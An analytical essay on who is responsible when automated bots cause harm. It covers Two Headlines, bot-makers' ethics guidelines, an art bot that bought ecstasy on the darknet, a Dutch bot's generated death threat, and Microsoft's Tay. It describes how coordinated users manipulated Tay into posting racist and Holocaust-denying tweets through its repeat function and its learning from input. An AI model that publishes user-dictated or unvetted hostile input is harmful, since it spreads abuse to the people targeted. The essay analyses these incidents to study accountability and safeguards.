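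The rule is harder to apply to a program that picks its targets at random. In April 2014 Two Headlines posted "Satan is real, says Malaysia Airlines". A big company like an airline is usually a fair target, but five weeks earlier one of Malaysia Airlines' planes had disappeared with 239 people on board. Kazemi didn't aim the joke at anyone. He could only decide which sources and kinds of swap to allow, and a day's headlines include many victims as well as politicians. *Ethical bot-making* adds that a joke that is fine from a particular author may come across badly from a bot, whose social position is unclear.

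*Ethical bot-making* has the broadest scope. The guidelines began as a response to some mishap with a bot, and collect ideas circulating among makers in an online chat group called #botALLY. They describe a bot as an extension of its creator's will. That claim, like Parrish's similar one, is too strong, but the guidelines also give a better reason for holding makers responsible. A bot's persona is only a set of instructions that the maker gave to a computer, so the maker can't blame the persona.

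The guidelines also reject the excuse that nobody can prevent all harm, since makers can always decide not to build the bot: "A bot which does not exist harms no-one." This is true, so the harm was avoidable, but it doesn't follow that building the bot was wrong. Almost any program that writes unpredictably might hurt someone someday, and if the guidelines ruled out all such programs, there would be little need for their advice on running one. Under the guidelines, makers should consider whether a bot's benefits outweigh its possible harm. The benefits probably did for Two Headlines, which made 199 acceptable jokes for every bad one. But once Kazemi had seen the bad jokes, he could no longer use those benefits to excuse leaving them in.

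Parker Higgins planned a bot that would go through popular songs from around 1900, digitised by the New York Public Library, but dropped the idea because much of the sheet music was extremely racist. In *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*, Higgins (2016) repeats what he told Jeong, that his bot is not him but he is responsible for it, rather as a parent is for a child.

Higgins may have been stricter than the guidelines required. They suggest that makers are responsible for more the more they alter their source, so a bot that recites *Huckleberry Finn* can include slurs that a bot shuffling the novel's vocabulary can't. Higgins's bot would presumably have posted the songs unaltered. But a racist song cover that turns up between two friends' tweets appears without the library catalogue that explained it, and the guidelines also warn that anyone can screenshot a post and share it without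 its context.

By the same reasoning, Kazemi was responsible for nearly everything Two Headlines posted, because his bot joined the halves that newspapers had written.

The rest of the advice is practical. Makers should vet their sources, especially text that strangers supply. They should imagine how someone could use the bot for harassment, because the harasser's guilt doesn't excuse the maker. They should watch what the bot posts, fix or remove it if it goes wrong, and make it obvious how to reach them. They should also use word filters, which are crude but useful because people forgive an accidental implication more easily than a slur. The last point is that makers will make mistakes anyway, and that what counts is how they respond. Kazemi met most of these standards in June 2015, and fewer of them a year earlier.

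In the *Botifesto*, published in February 2016, Woolley, Parrish and eleven others were less strict with makers. They thought that makers should examine and state the values behind their bots, and that liking messiness did not justify releasing just anything. They also warned that blaming the human behind a bot "can be sorely misplaced", because that person may not have meant things to go badly.

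That person is still responsible for explaining what happened and repairing the harm. The group framed the question better when it asked journalists, whose bots might libel someone by using inaccurate information, whether they were prepared to deal with the consequences when a bot did something they would never choose to do.

The *Botifesto* went further than the other documents in asking platforms, governments and citizens to get involved. The two values it offered to guide them were keeping bots from interfering in people's important decisions and protecting democratic debate. It opposed banning bots altogether because a ban would also remove useful ones such as @congressedits, which reported anonymous Wikipedia edits made from inside the US Congress. It proposed no complaints procedure or penalties.

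### A bot that only said hello

In *Hello, Twitter Bot!*, Henriksen and Wang (2022) criticised a different kind of bot ethics, developed in management and computer science. They wrote that discussion in those fields kept returning to telling bots from humans and finding the culprit. They considered both tasks important but thought that people would often have to respond to an account without knowing what was behind it.

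One of their examples is @Horse_ebooks, an account that became popular for charming nonsense such as "Everything happens so much". A Russian web developer had set it up, but from 2011 Jacob Bakkila, a BuzzFeed employee, secretly wrote the posts by hand. Fans felt betrayed when this came out in 2013. The case also matters for responsibility, because readers would probably have blamed the algorithm if Bakkila had written something cruel.

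Henriksen and Wang, who had no programming experience, then built their own bot, which searched Twitter for the hashtag #hello and replied "hello". They knew it would only ever post that word, which no blocklist would catch, but they could not predict whom it would greet. It replied to advertisers, other bots and a cat in a "Make America Great Again" hat, but never to the friends they had asked to try it. Some people answered warmly, asking how it was or hoping it was safe in the pandemic, and one of the makers felt guilty for letting a script raise these people's expectations.

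By Kazemi's rules, the guilt came simply from contacting people who had written #hello but had not agreed to hear from a bot. Henriksen and Wang treated the hashtag as an invitation of sorts, but the bot's profile apparently said only that it had heard the person's hello, not that it was a program. They also didn't check what the bot was doing until more than two weeks after starting it. *Ethical bot-making* would have warned them about both problems, so their criticism of academic bot ethics applies much less to the rules that makers had written for themselves.

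They took the idea of responsibility as readiness to respond, even to something unexpected that one can't identify, from the philosopher Donna Haraway. They also quoted the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argues that people remain implicated in the future of what they create even if they can't control it. For makers, this means that losing control doesn't end the duty to watch and repair, which is close to what Kazemi and the others had been telling each other.

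Henriksen and Wang's proposal to treat the bot as a companion is less convincing. One of them wrote about sharing accountability with it "at least to a certain extent". They acknowledged that some of their language would make the bot sound human, and they meant that language as an experiment. But their bot was a rule with one trigger and one reply, so nobody would have answered for any share of accountability assigned to it.

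### Who could make anyone follow the rules

Once installed, wordfilter enforced a maker's rule automatically by checking every sentence. But makers didn't have to install it, and those who did could empty its list of blocked words with one command.

For everything that code couldn't check, the makers relied on each other. Kazemi credited the crowd at Open Source Bridge with inspiring him to finish his detector, and hobbyists who want their friends to like their bots have a reason to listen when a friend can't bear to read one. That pressure works only on people who care about it. It didn't work on whoever ran Robot J McCarthy, a bot Kazemi had complained about publicly in 2013 under its account name, @RedScareBot. It didn't work on large companies either, as the makers discovered in March 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay without what they considered basic precautions. Under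 the makers' rules, an injured person could complain only to the maker, and only if the maker had left an address.

Twitter was the only party with real power over the bots, because it could suspend their accounts. Kazemi offered his etiquette partly to help makers avoid suspension. But Twitter's rules covered only part of what the makers cared about. The company objected to mass following, flooding popular hashtags and excessive posting, all of which a computer can count. Two Headlines could have kept making jokes about men in dresses without breaking those rules.

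Twitter later began checking makers in advance. In the early 2010s it had encouraged people to build on its service, but by the time Henriksen and Wang made their bot, it required makers to apply, stating who they were and what the bot was for. The application may deter spammers, and it leaves a record of whom to ask if something goes wrong. But Kazemi could have filled it in honestly and still not foreseen his bot's jokes.

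Twitter's penalties also didn't match the harm very well. Robot J McCarthy was able to post two and a half million tweets. Twitter shut down the hello bot for spamming, restored it for reasons its makers never learned, and stopped it for good on 23 September 2020, after 1,749 tweets. That last penalty only removed the bot's permission to post, and when Henriksen and Wang checked in February 2021, their program was still searching Twitter for people saying hello.

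## A drug-buying art bot and a tweeted threat: two police cases, 2015

Fowler and Kazemi answered to customers, followers and platforms, but in early 2015 the authorities in two countries investigated what bots had done. A Swiss prosecutor seized ecstasy pills that an art group's program had bought at random, and Dutch police questioned a man about a threat that his Twitter bot had assembled from his old tweets. Nobody had specifically chosen the pills or the threat. But the artists had sent their program to a market full of illegal goods, while the Dutch man had only let a bot rearrange his own words.

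### A shopper with $100 a week

Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote Random Darknet Shopper for an exhibition at the Kunst Halle, a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The darknet is a part of the internet that people reach with software that hides who they are. Once a week, the program bought a random item for no more than $100 in bitcoin from a darknet marketplace called Agora. It had each item sent to the gallery, which displayed whatever arrived.

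The artists wanted to see how anonymous buyers and sellers come to trust each other. According to Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* (2015), all 12 items arrived, and a seller who couldn't supply a handbag returned the money. The program bought fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, cigarettes from Moldova, a set of fire brigade master keys, a scan of a Hungarian passport and the details of a Visa card. Its sixth order, from Germany, was ten yellow ecstasy pills stamped with the Twitter bird. They came vacuum-packed inside a DVD case, and the gallery displayed them with the other items.

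Smoljo described the program as completely automated, with one exception. CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014) reported that a person had to solve the captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, when the bot logged in to Agora. If the site asked for one at every login, as seems likely, somebody helped the bot log in each week, including the weeks after the pills arrived. ZKM's *Random Darknet Shopper*, a German museum's description of the work, calls the shopping "uninfluenced by the artists". But the artists did influence whether the bot kept buying, though not which items it picked.

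However random the purchase was, people also supplied the bitcoin, unpacked the parcels and chose to display the ecstasy pills in a gallery for two months. Smoljo told CoinDesk that gallery staff might have to collect deliveries from the post office, which could leave them in possession of illegal drugs. A Techdirt reader argued that even if the artists weren't guilty of buying the pills, they could still be guilty of possession, because they had deliberately kept them instead of destroying them or handing them to the police.

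### The seizure and the return

On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the whole work, including the computer that held the program. Weisskopf told Christie (2017), in *Why did Swiss police arrest an algorithm?*, that a state attorney and a police officer had walked in without a search warrant and that the scene was "totally chaotic". The officials sealed what they took so nobody could touch it until the artists had a chance to dispute the seizure before a judge.

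As far as the artists could tell, the prosecutor wanted to destroy the drugs before they could endanger anyone. This doesn't explain why the office waited until the exhibition ended, since visitors had been walking past the pills since early November. Some people suspected the artists of calling the police themselves to improve the story. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, an interview from later that year, Smoljo said this would have been a very intelligent thing to do but hadn't occurred to them.

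The officials had seized a computer, which reporters described as the arrest of a robot. Christie points out that the artists could have built an identical copy of the program without much difficulty. They never needed to, because in April the prosecutor returned everything except the pills. The authorities had destroyed those after they tested positive for MDMA, the drug in ecstasy.

The prosecutor's reasons are known mainly from the artists' account. They reported that the prosecutor, in the order dropping the case, called possession of the ecstasy "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" and found that the public interest in the questions the work raised outweighed a small risk to others. TechRadar's *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online* quotes a police spokesperson who gave simpler reasons: the pills were safe where they were, and the group had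 never intended to sell or take them.

The case never went to trial, although Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, quotes the artists as saying that they and the bot had been "cleared of all charges". The reported reasons for not bringing charges all concern what the artists did with the pills and why, and don't mention the randomness of the purchase. The authorities therefore never had to decide whether a program's independence excuses the people who run it.

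The prosecutor's priorities were also strange. Christie reports that the authorities cared only about the ecstasy. Ten sealed pills in an art gallery endangered hardly anyone, while a passport scan and a card number, which Christie describes as working, could cost people money if they were genuine. The scan and the card number apparently went back to the artists along with the jeans.

### "We executed the code"

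The group's description of the project asked who is liable when a robot breaks the law "on its own initiative". Sophos, a computer security company whose news site covered the seizure, noted that the artists had already answered this in a Guardian interview, saying "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". They added that, according to their lawyer and the Swiss constitution, art in the public interest is allowed to be free.

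The artists said that the purchase was their act and that artistic freedom entitled them to make it. These claims are consistent, and the second depends on the first. If the bot had been acting for itself, its shopping would not have been the artists' work, and they could hardly have claimed artistic freedom for it.

Artists took this view of their procedures long before Twitter. *Generative Art Theory* (Galanter, 2016) repeats a definition of generative art that Galanter first published in 2003. It covers any art practice in which the artist uses a system "set into motion with some degree of autonomy" that contributes to or produces a finished work. The system may be a computer program, a chemical reaction or a set of written rules, but the artist must hand over some control to it. Piero Manzoni's rule of painting only in white doesn't count, because he still made every decision at the canvas.

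Galanter uses "autonomy" to mean only that the system runs without the artist making moment-to-moment decisions, as some robots find their way without a driver. The word doesn't imply free will. Weisskopf used it the same way when she called the group's bots "not intelligent, but autonomous", and added that all software is a bot in that sense.

On this view the artist's work is choosing the procedure. The conceptual artist Sol LeWitt wrote in 1967 that the idea "becomes a machine that makes the art", as quoted in Generative Aesthetics' page of reading notes, *to be read* (2014). LeWitt thought the artist should make all the decisions beforehand and that carrying them out was a "perfunctory affair". According to Galanter, the composer John Cage used chance to free himself from attachment to particular sounds. Cage couldn't foresee the results, but people generally accept them as his artistic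 expression.

"We also like to introduce an element of losing control," Weisskopf told Exposing the Invisible, explaining that randomness lets the bots act separately from the artists. So Bitnik chose which control to give up. The artists still decided the market, the budget and the address, and could stop whenever they liked.

Galanter discusses authorship as a question of credit and expression, and artists can easily claim an unforeseen result when the worst possible outcome is an ugly chord. Writers in this tradition have said less about blame. Still, it would be unfair for artists to take credit for interesting results but disown illegal ones. Bitnik didn't try to do this, and its answer to the Guardian is better than the question in its publicity. But being the author of an act doesn't make someone guilty of a crime, because guilt usually depends on the person's state of mind.

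### How surprised could the artists be?

In *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, the law professor Ryan Calo explains that he had raised almost exactly this case as a hypothetical on a panel before it happened. He based it on a bot of Kazemi's that bought random things on Amazon. If such a bot bought something illegal, the result might be what Calo called "crimes without perpetrators", because its programmer might escape criminal liability if she had intended to surprise herself and not to buy contraband.

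Calo was less sympathetic once a real bot was shopping on the darknet. The Mary Sue's *Welp, Computers are Ordering Illegal Drugs From the Internet Now* quotes his analysis, which concerns American law. The artists have an argument that they didn't break a statute that forbids *knowingly* buying drugs, but they may well be guilty under one that forbids doing so *recklessly*, because they could be "substantially certain" of some unlawful outcome. Calo also presumed that they wanted contraband to make the show more exciting. He wrote that leaving the bot in the darknet until it found some is hard to distinguish from intent.

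The artists had asked a lawyer about illegal deliveries before the exhibition opened, so the pills can't have surprised them much, although The Mary Sue said they came as a surprise. A reporter for The World (2015) who looked at Agora thought it was mostly about drugs, and Weisskopf agreed that this wasn't inaccurate.

How likely were the pills? If every listing the bot could afford had the same chance of selection, then over 12 orders

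chance of at least one drug purchase = 1 − (1 − share of drug listings)¹²

| Share of affordable listings that are drugs | Chance of at least one drug purchase in 12 orders |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 72% |
| One in four | 97% |
| One in two | more than 99.9% |

Only one of the 12 orders was for drugs, and an early report that the bot had mainly bought drugs was wrong. If half the listings had been drugs, the chance of getting so few would have been about 1 in 315, so either drugs made up a smaller share of the cheaper goods or the program did not give every listing an equal chance. But even if each order had only a one in ten chance of being drugs, the artists should have expected some to arrive, though they could not have known which week or what kind.

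Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, consider several variations of the case. In one, the artists set up the bot intending it to buy drugs, or knowing that it will. The bot is then a mere instrument, like a small child sent to do the buying, and the artists are the perpetrators. In another, the artists neither want nor expect it to buy drugs but take an unreasonable risk by letting it shop on the darknet with no limits on what it may buy. Their guilt then depends on whether the offence requires intention or if recklessness or negligence is enough.

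The real artists fall between these versions. They didn't know that the bot would buy drugs, but they had considered the possibility and taken legal advice. That is more than carelessness, and some legal systems treat a person who foresees a result and accepts it as having intended it. Lagioia and Sartor also consider a bot that exceeds its makers' plan, for example by buying weapons when they wanted drugs. The makers could also be liable for the weapons if a reasonable person would have foreseen that purchase.

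A Techdirt reader suggested distinguishing this case from Calo's original hypothetical by where the bot shops. The artists should be held responsible for the pills because they chose a black market, but someone whose bot shops only at legal stores and buys something illegal there should not be. That seems right, and it means that Kazemi and Bitnik could have very different excuses for what their bots buy, even though Kazemi's Amazon bot and Bitnik's bot follow nearly the same rule.

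### A threat made of old tweets

On 11 February 2015, a month after the Swiss seizure, the Amsterdam developer Jeffry van der Goot tweeted that police had just visited him at home about a death threat his bot had made. In further tweets, collected by The Daily Dot, he explained that the bot tried to make new sentences from random chunks of everything he had ever tweeted, much as a Markov chain does. The bot's tweet mentioned an event in Amsterdam and, according to Motherboard, included the sentence "I seriously want to kill people."

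Dutch police dealt with threatening tweets regularly. DutchNews' *Every day Dutch police check 200 threatening tweets* (2013) reported that people in the Netherlands sent some 35,000 threatening tweets a day, and that the police looked more closely at about 200 and arrested or warned somebody almost daily. A tweet that combined a wish to kill with a local event was an obvious one to check. Van der Goot called the interview terrifying, but said he couldn't really blame the police for taking the tweet seriously. They wanted him to explain what had happened and delete the account, and he did both.

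The reports disagree on some points that matter for responsibility:

- **Whom the bot threatened.** Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* said that this might be the first time police had had to respond to a "robot-on-robot threat of violence". Van der Goot said that the tweet was a reply to another bot but was not directed at it. If so, the people with reason to worry were those going to the event.
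- **Which language it used.** Van der Goot told the bot's maker that it was in Dutch, so the English sentence that the press quoted is presumably a translation.
- **Who made the bot.** Motherboard says that a bot designer known as Wxcafe built it for van der Goot. Elezea's *Bots and the law* (2015) quotes the journalist Kashmir Hill, who named the author of the software as Clément Hertling, a university student in Paris. These seem to be the same person.

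The early coverage also relied on van der Goot's word for nearly everything, and Splinter acknowledged that the story might be a hoax. The reports don't include the police's side.

Van der Goot was surprised to learn that "*I'm* responsible for what the bot says, since it's under my name" and because its tweets were made from his words. The second reason is weak. He had written the words, as he put it, "but not with meaning and in that order", and almost anybody's old tweets contain enough words to make a threat. His name is a better reason, because people who saw the tweet would connect it with him. His ability to take the account down was an even better reason for the police to go to him.

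Wxcafe, who could have designed the program differently, apologised to van der Goot. Calo doubted that the law would go after Wxcafe. In Stanford CIS's *Who do we blame when a robot threatens to kill people?*, which excerpts Hill's article, Calo says it would probably look at whoever put the technology into play. He says criminal law can't pursue the breeder of a dangerous dog, only the person who lets it loose. That comparison fits a general tool that anyone could feed with tweets better than a bot built for one customer. Motherboard says Wxcafe built this one for van der Goot, in which case he knew exactly who would use it.

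Hertling proposed that Twitter let bots identify themselves clearly, so that people, including the police, could ignore what they say when it becomes a problem. A label would have saved the detectives some confusion. But the police still couldn't safely ignore a threat from a labeled account, because a person might be writing the tweets, as Jacob Bakkila did for two years at @Horse_ebooks.

### Would a filter have helped?

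Van der Goot told Hill that it might be possible to build a blocklist into a bot, but that it would be functionally useless. Motherboard disagreed, citing Kazemi, who said that his bots had a universal list of hate speech to exclude and that he took images from relatively safe sources, such as the first page of Google's results. He also compared running a bot to signing up for a customer service job.

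Kazemi's own list, Wordfilter, would probably not have stopped this tweet, though he is right about bots in general. Wordfilter checks for slurs, and "I seriously want to kill people" doesn't contain one. Van der Goot would have had to add "kill" himself, along with the equivalent Dutch verbs, since the bot was apparently writing in Dutch.

The bot could only use words its owner had already tweeted, so he could easily have searched his archive for violent verbs and removed those tweets from the source. He would have lost some harmless jokes about killing time, which is a small loss for a hobby bot. The filter would have missed threats such as "See you all at the concert, it will be your last", which contains no violent word. It would still have been useful, because it would have stopped the plainest threats, which are the most likely to lead to a police visit.

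Filters may also matter in court. David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer who specialises in online issues, told Motherboard that the legal position of bot makers was uncharted ground. He said Canadian criminal law requires intent to commit a crime, but that for certain offences recklessness in letting something happen is enough. He could imagine prosecutors charging a bot's maker with mischief, though he thought a conviction would be harder to get. The questions would be what the person intended, whether they could or should have imagined the trouble, and whether they were "reckless or willfully blind to the consequences". Motherboard concluded that a maker who takes steps to reduce the risk is in a better position, even if some bad sentences get through. That makes sense, since it is difficult to call someone reckless about a danger they tried to prevent.

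### Inviting trouble and being surprised by it

Fraser was not discussing Dutch or Swiss law, but his questions bring out the difference between the two cases.

| State of mind | The artists and the drugs | Van der Goot and the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Intention: wanting the result | Possible; Calo presumed that they wanted contraband | No sign of it |
| Recklessness: seeing a serious risk and taking it without good reason | Yes, unless the artistic purpose was a good reason | Only if the possibility had occurred to him |
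| Wilful blindness: suspecting something and choosing not to look | No; they asked a lawyer and put the pills on display | No sign of it |
| Negligence: missing a risk that a careful person would see | No; they saw it | Perhaps, as he could have searched his tweets |

Van der Goot could have foreseen, if he had thought about it, that the bot would eventually post a threat. Suppose one in 10,000 of its sentences reads as a threat and it posts 20 sentences a day. The chance of at least one threat in a year is then about 52 per cent. But few people would work this out before switching on a toy, and it would be harsh to call someone a criminal for not doing so. After the police visit, he no longer had that excuse. If he had put the bot back online unchanged and it had threatened someone again, he would have been reckless in the ordinary sense.

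The artists' position was different from the start because risk was central to their work. A bot that could only buy legal goods would have made a duller exhibition, and the debate that the prosecutor found valuable depended on the bot buying something like the pills. The artists' foresight made them more responsible, but it also gave them time to find a lawyer, a gallery and a justification. Van der Goot had none of these when the detectives arrived, and he deleted his bot the same day. Fraser doubted that police in Canada could have obtained a court order forcing someone to delete a bot.

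The man whose bot tweeted the threat was less prepared, and his bot's output was arguably worse too. A threat against a named event can frighten people whether or not a person meant it, unlike sealed pills in a gallery. In both cases the authorities got rid of the apparent danger, the pills in one and the account in the other, and then left the people alone.

According to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), the artists ran the shopper again at a London gallery from December 2015 and in Ljubljana the following February. British authorities might have been less lenient than the Swiss. Lagioia and Sartor warn that other countries may not protect art as Switzerland did. The British National Crime Agency had already commented on the first run, calling the question of guilt "very unusual" and saying that it would have to assess any case individually, but that buying ecstasy in the UK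 was obviously illegal.

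## Microsoft's Tay and the company guidelines that followed, 2016–2018

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Van der Goot's bot could only rearrange words from his own tweets, but Tay also took words from whoever talked to it. Within a day it had posted tweets denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler, and Microsoft switched it off. Microsoft could have paid for as many testers and moderators as it wanted, whereas Fowler had five workers and Kazemi looked after his bots alone.

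Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, gave the company's account that Friday in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Tay was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and wondered whether a similar program would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, tested Tay with varied groups of users and stress-tested it. They then released it on Twitter, expecting it to improve by talking to more people.

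Tay posted 90,000 tweets in less than 24 hours, according to Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* gives 16 hours as Tay's time online. If both figures are right, Tay averaged about 5,600 tweets an hour.

### Tweets that users dictated and tweets that Tay composed

Some of Tay's offensive tweets came from its "repeat after me" function, which let users decide exactly what it would post. BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Tay parroted one user's message about building a wall and making Mexico pay for it, a slogan of Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Users wrote tweets like this one, and Tay only published them. Microsoft couldn't know which sentences people would choose, but it is hard to see how anyone could add such a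 function to a public account without expecting abuse.

Tay produced some of the others without a user dictating them. The Guardian found one in an ordinary chat, reprinted in Mind Matters (2018), in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about failing to choose between Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, and Tay replied "taylor swift rapes us daily".

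Users may still have supplied parts of these replies. Quartz says that Tay absorbed new information immediately. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond described the process as "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". If Hammond was right, Tay worked a little like a Markov chain whose source text grew with every conversation. The reply about Taylor Swift could then have included a phrase that a troll had typed an hour earlier, in which case trolls would share the blame. But the words could also have come from data that Microsoft itself had chosen and collected before the launch.

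Microsoft never disclosed which of Tay's bad tweets users had dictated. When BuzzFeed News asked in 2016 how Tay worked, the company replied that this was "part of the special sauce". Lee wrote that attackers had exploited "a vulnerability", but he didn't say what it was. Hammond hoped that Tay would come back and identify the source of every tweet.

Protecting "special sauce" is a reason to keep a secret from competitors, though a company can also have a good reason not to disclose a weakness that attackers might exploit again, especially as XiaoIce was still running and may have had the same weakness. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies automated news bots, told Popular Science that Microsoft might have faced less anger if it had been open about its training data and methods.

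### What Lee took responsibility for

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. The company first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (quoted in Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). It then told Popular Science that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". By Friday Lee was calling this "a coordinated attack", but he also admitted that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight".

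BuzzFeed News reports that people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan conspired to get Tay to repeat racist views. They deserve much of the blame, as does the visitor who tricks the library's poetry bot in the invented example at the start.

Lee accepted Microsoft's share of the responsibility, writing, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." "Full responsibility" here covers only a failure of foresight, and a narrow one, because Lee had just written that Microsoft was prepared for many kinds of abuse and had missed only "this specific attack".

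That leaves out most of what Microsoft decided. It chose to let strangers' words into Tay's public replies, to include a repeat function and to publish thousands of tweets an hour, apparently without anyone approving them. Microsoft could have made these design choices differently without foreseeing any particular attack. Lee also wrote that the tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay". This is wrong about the dictated tweets, just as Fowler's "computer error" was wrong, because a program with a repeat function is working properly when it repeats things.

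Lee apologised for the tweets themselves, whereas Fowler had apologised for the response. But Lee explained much less than Fowler had. He called the tweets "offensive and hurtful" but, unlike Kazemi, didn't say who had been hurt, whether Jews, Black people, women or anyone else.

He ended by writing that Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that getting AI right requires repeated trials with many people, "often in public forums". He also wanted to do this without offending anyone. These aims are difficult to reconcile, because mistakes that a company needs to make in public will affect some members of the public, as they did the people Tay insulted, who had not volunteered.

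Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about AI ethics, was kinder to Microsoft. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), she wrote that the company should have known better, because the established state of the art was higher, but she credited it with owning its mistake. She contrasted this with a talk by Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who, by her account, insisted that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency. Bryson replied that moral agency is only a tiny part of agency, so a program can do things in the world without being something we can blame. She was right to prefer Lee's response to Veale's, though Veale's was a low standard for comparison.

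### What the bot makers would have done

On the day of Lee's apology, Motherboard published an article by Sarah Jeong called "How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist", which both Rosenberg and Boing Boing quote. The bot makers Jeong interviewed thought anyone in their field would have foreseen the trouble. One, known as thricedotted, said that you should never let an algorithm "mindlessly devour" data you haven't vetted, and that Microsoft must have known what people post on Twitter. The bot makers' own written rules also tell them to be careful with text from strangers.

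Kazemi's advice to run a program a million times and skim the output was also about Tay, but it suits Two Headlines better because that bot's jokes depended only on the news. Tay's replies depended on what people typed, so a million friendly test conversations might have revealed no problems. Microsoft needed testers who would try to make Tay say terrible things. Lee's description suggests a different emphasis, because he wrote that the stress tests were "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience".

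Kazemi also makes his bots seem "inhuman and alien", because he thinks an insult from an obvious machine hurts less. Microsoft, by contrast, gave Tay slang and a young woman's face.

The makers and other experts disagreed about word lists. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quotes Parker Higgins as telling Jeong that stopping a bot from using slurs is easy and takes one more line of code. Alex Champandard, who ran a bot that turned people's pictures into paintings, told Popular Science that no finite list of banned words would solve the problem. He added that a list of permitted replies would defeat the purpose of a chatbot.

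Both were right, but about different tweets. Even a short list of blocked words for a teenage chatbot would have included "Hitler" and "rape", which would have stopped the replies about Ricky Gervais and Taylor Swift. A list would not have stopped the slogan about the wall or a "yes" to someone asking whether the Holocaust was a hoax, because neither reply contains a word to block. Microsoft had some filters, but Lee didn't say what they checked for or why these replies got through.

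### Could anyone have tended Tay by hand?

Rob Dubbin's bot Olivia Taters imitated a teenage girl on Twitter before Tay did, and the website Ftrain remarked that Dubbin "did it better first". Olivia replied only to people who had agreed to hear from a robot by following it. Dubbin told Jeong that his constant adjusting and deleting took "effort and policing at a small scale". He was astonished that anyone would let a bot tweet "ten thousand times an hour" and not expect to regret it.

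Tay's average was closer to half that, but still far too much for one person. The figures below for the hobby bot and for replies per XiaoIce user are assumptions.

| Bot | Posts | Time to read them at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| A hobby bot that posts 100 times a day | 100 | about 8 minutes |
| Tay in its 16 hours online | 90,000 | 125 hours |
| A bot with XiaoIce's 40 million users, at ten replies each per day | 400 million a day | about 556,000 hours a day |

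Eight people reading at the same time could have kept up with Tay's replies. Sixteen is more realistic, because they would also have needed to read what each user had said to avoid approving the "yes" about the Holocaust. Sixteen moderators for a launch day would have cost Microsoft almost nothing. Keeping sixteen people reading around the clock would have required about 67 full-time staff, which is a lot for a free chatbot but not impossible. A bot as popular as XiaoIce would need about 69,000 people working eight hours every day just to read the replies, so Dubbin's method could not have lasted if Tay had become that popular.

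The volume of tweets also makes rare failures certain. Champandard said that political attacks on reply bots do happen, even if only 0.05 per cent of the time. At that rate, 90,000 tweets would include 45 bad ones, and a newspaper needs only three or four screenshots for a story.

But Microsoft chose the volume of tweets. It could have opened Tay to a few thousand people who had signed up and added more as it learned what went wrong. It could also have had a person review the tweets that a filter held back. If a broad word list had caught one tweet in 20, one person could have checked all 4,500 of them in a little over six hours, and people would hardly have noticed a short delay.

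Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots remember details within a conversation, but that a supervisor has to approve anything a user teaches a bot before the bot can use it with everyone else. Reviewing what a bot learns takes less work than reviewing its replies, because one approved fact can appear in thousands of them. Users of 4chan tried several times to corrupt the company's best-known bot, Mitsuku, and failed. Supervisor approval wouldn't have stopped the tweets that users dictated to Tay, because Microsoft would have had to remove the repeat function to prevent those.

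### "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse"

The bot makers thought Microsoft should have foreseen this kind of attack. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, went further and argued that it was responsible even if it couldn't have. They were writing about learning software, by which they mean any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

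1. Developers normally test a program and then release it, and after that its code stays the same. When it fails, somebody can usually connect the failure to the code and fix it.
2. Learning software goes on changing after release, so the program that fails is no longer the one the developers tested.
3. The developers therefore cannot be confident about how it will behave, and they know this before they release it.
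4. So even if they can't anticipate a particular failure, they should anticipate that there will be some failure they didn't anticipate, and reduce the risk beforehand.

In his apology, Lee took responsibility for missing one specific attack. On this argument, the attack was only an example of a weakness that all such software has, and Microsoft's mistake was to release Tay without being ready for surprises.

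Miller and colleagues regard human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, as the minimum duty of professional developers. They point out that if someone had stopped the bad tweets before publication, the attackers would not have known they were succeeding and would probably have given up. They don't calculate how many people this would take, but launch day seems to have required about sixteen. They also ask whether Microsoft took Tay down because of the tweets or the outcry, which Lee's account leaves unclear.

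They also demand a controlled environment for the first stage of learning, stricter testing, openness about what developers don't know, and regulation, with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. They think such a board would probably have rejected Tay. They say Microsoft should have used volunteers and controlled the bot's input. Volunteers would have agreed to see some mistakes, which would also have resolved the conflict in Lee's last paragraph.

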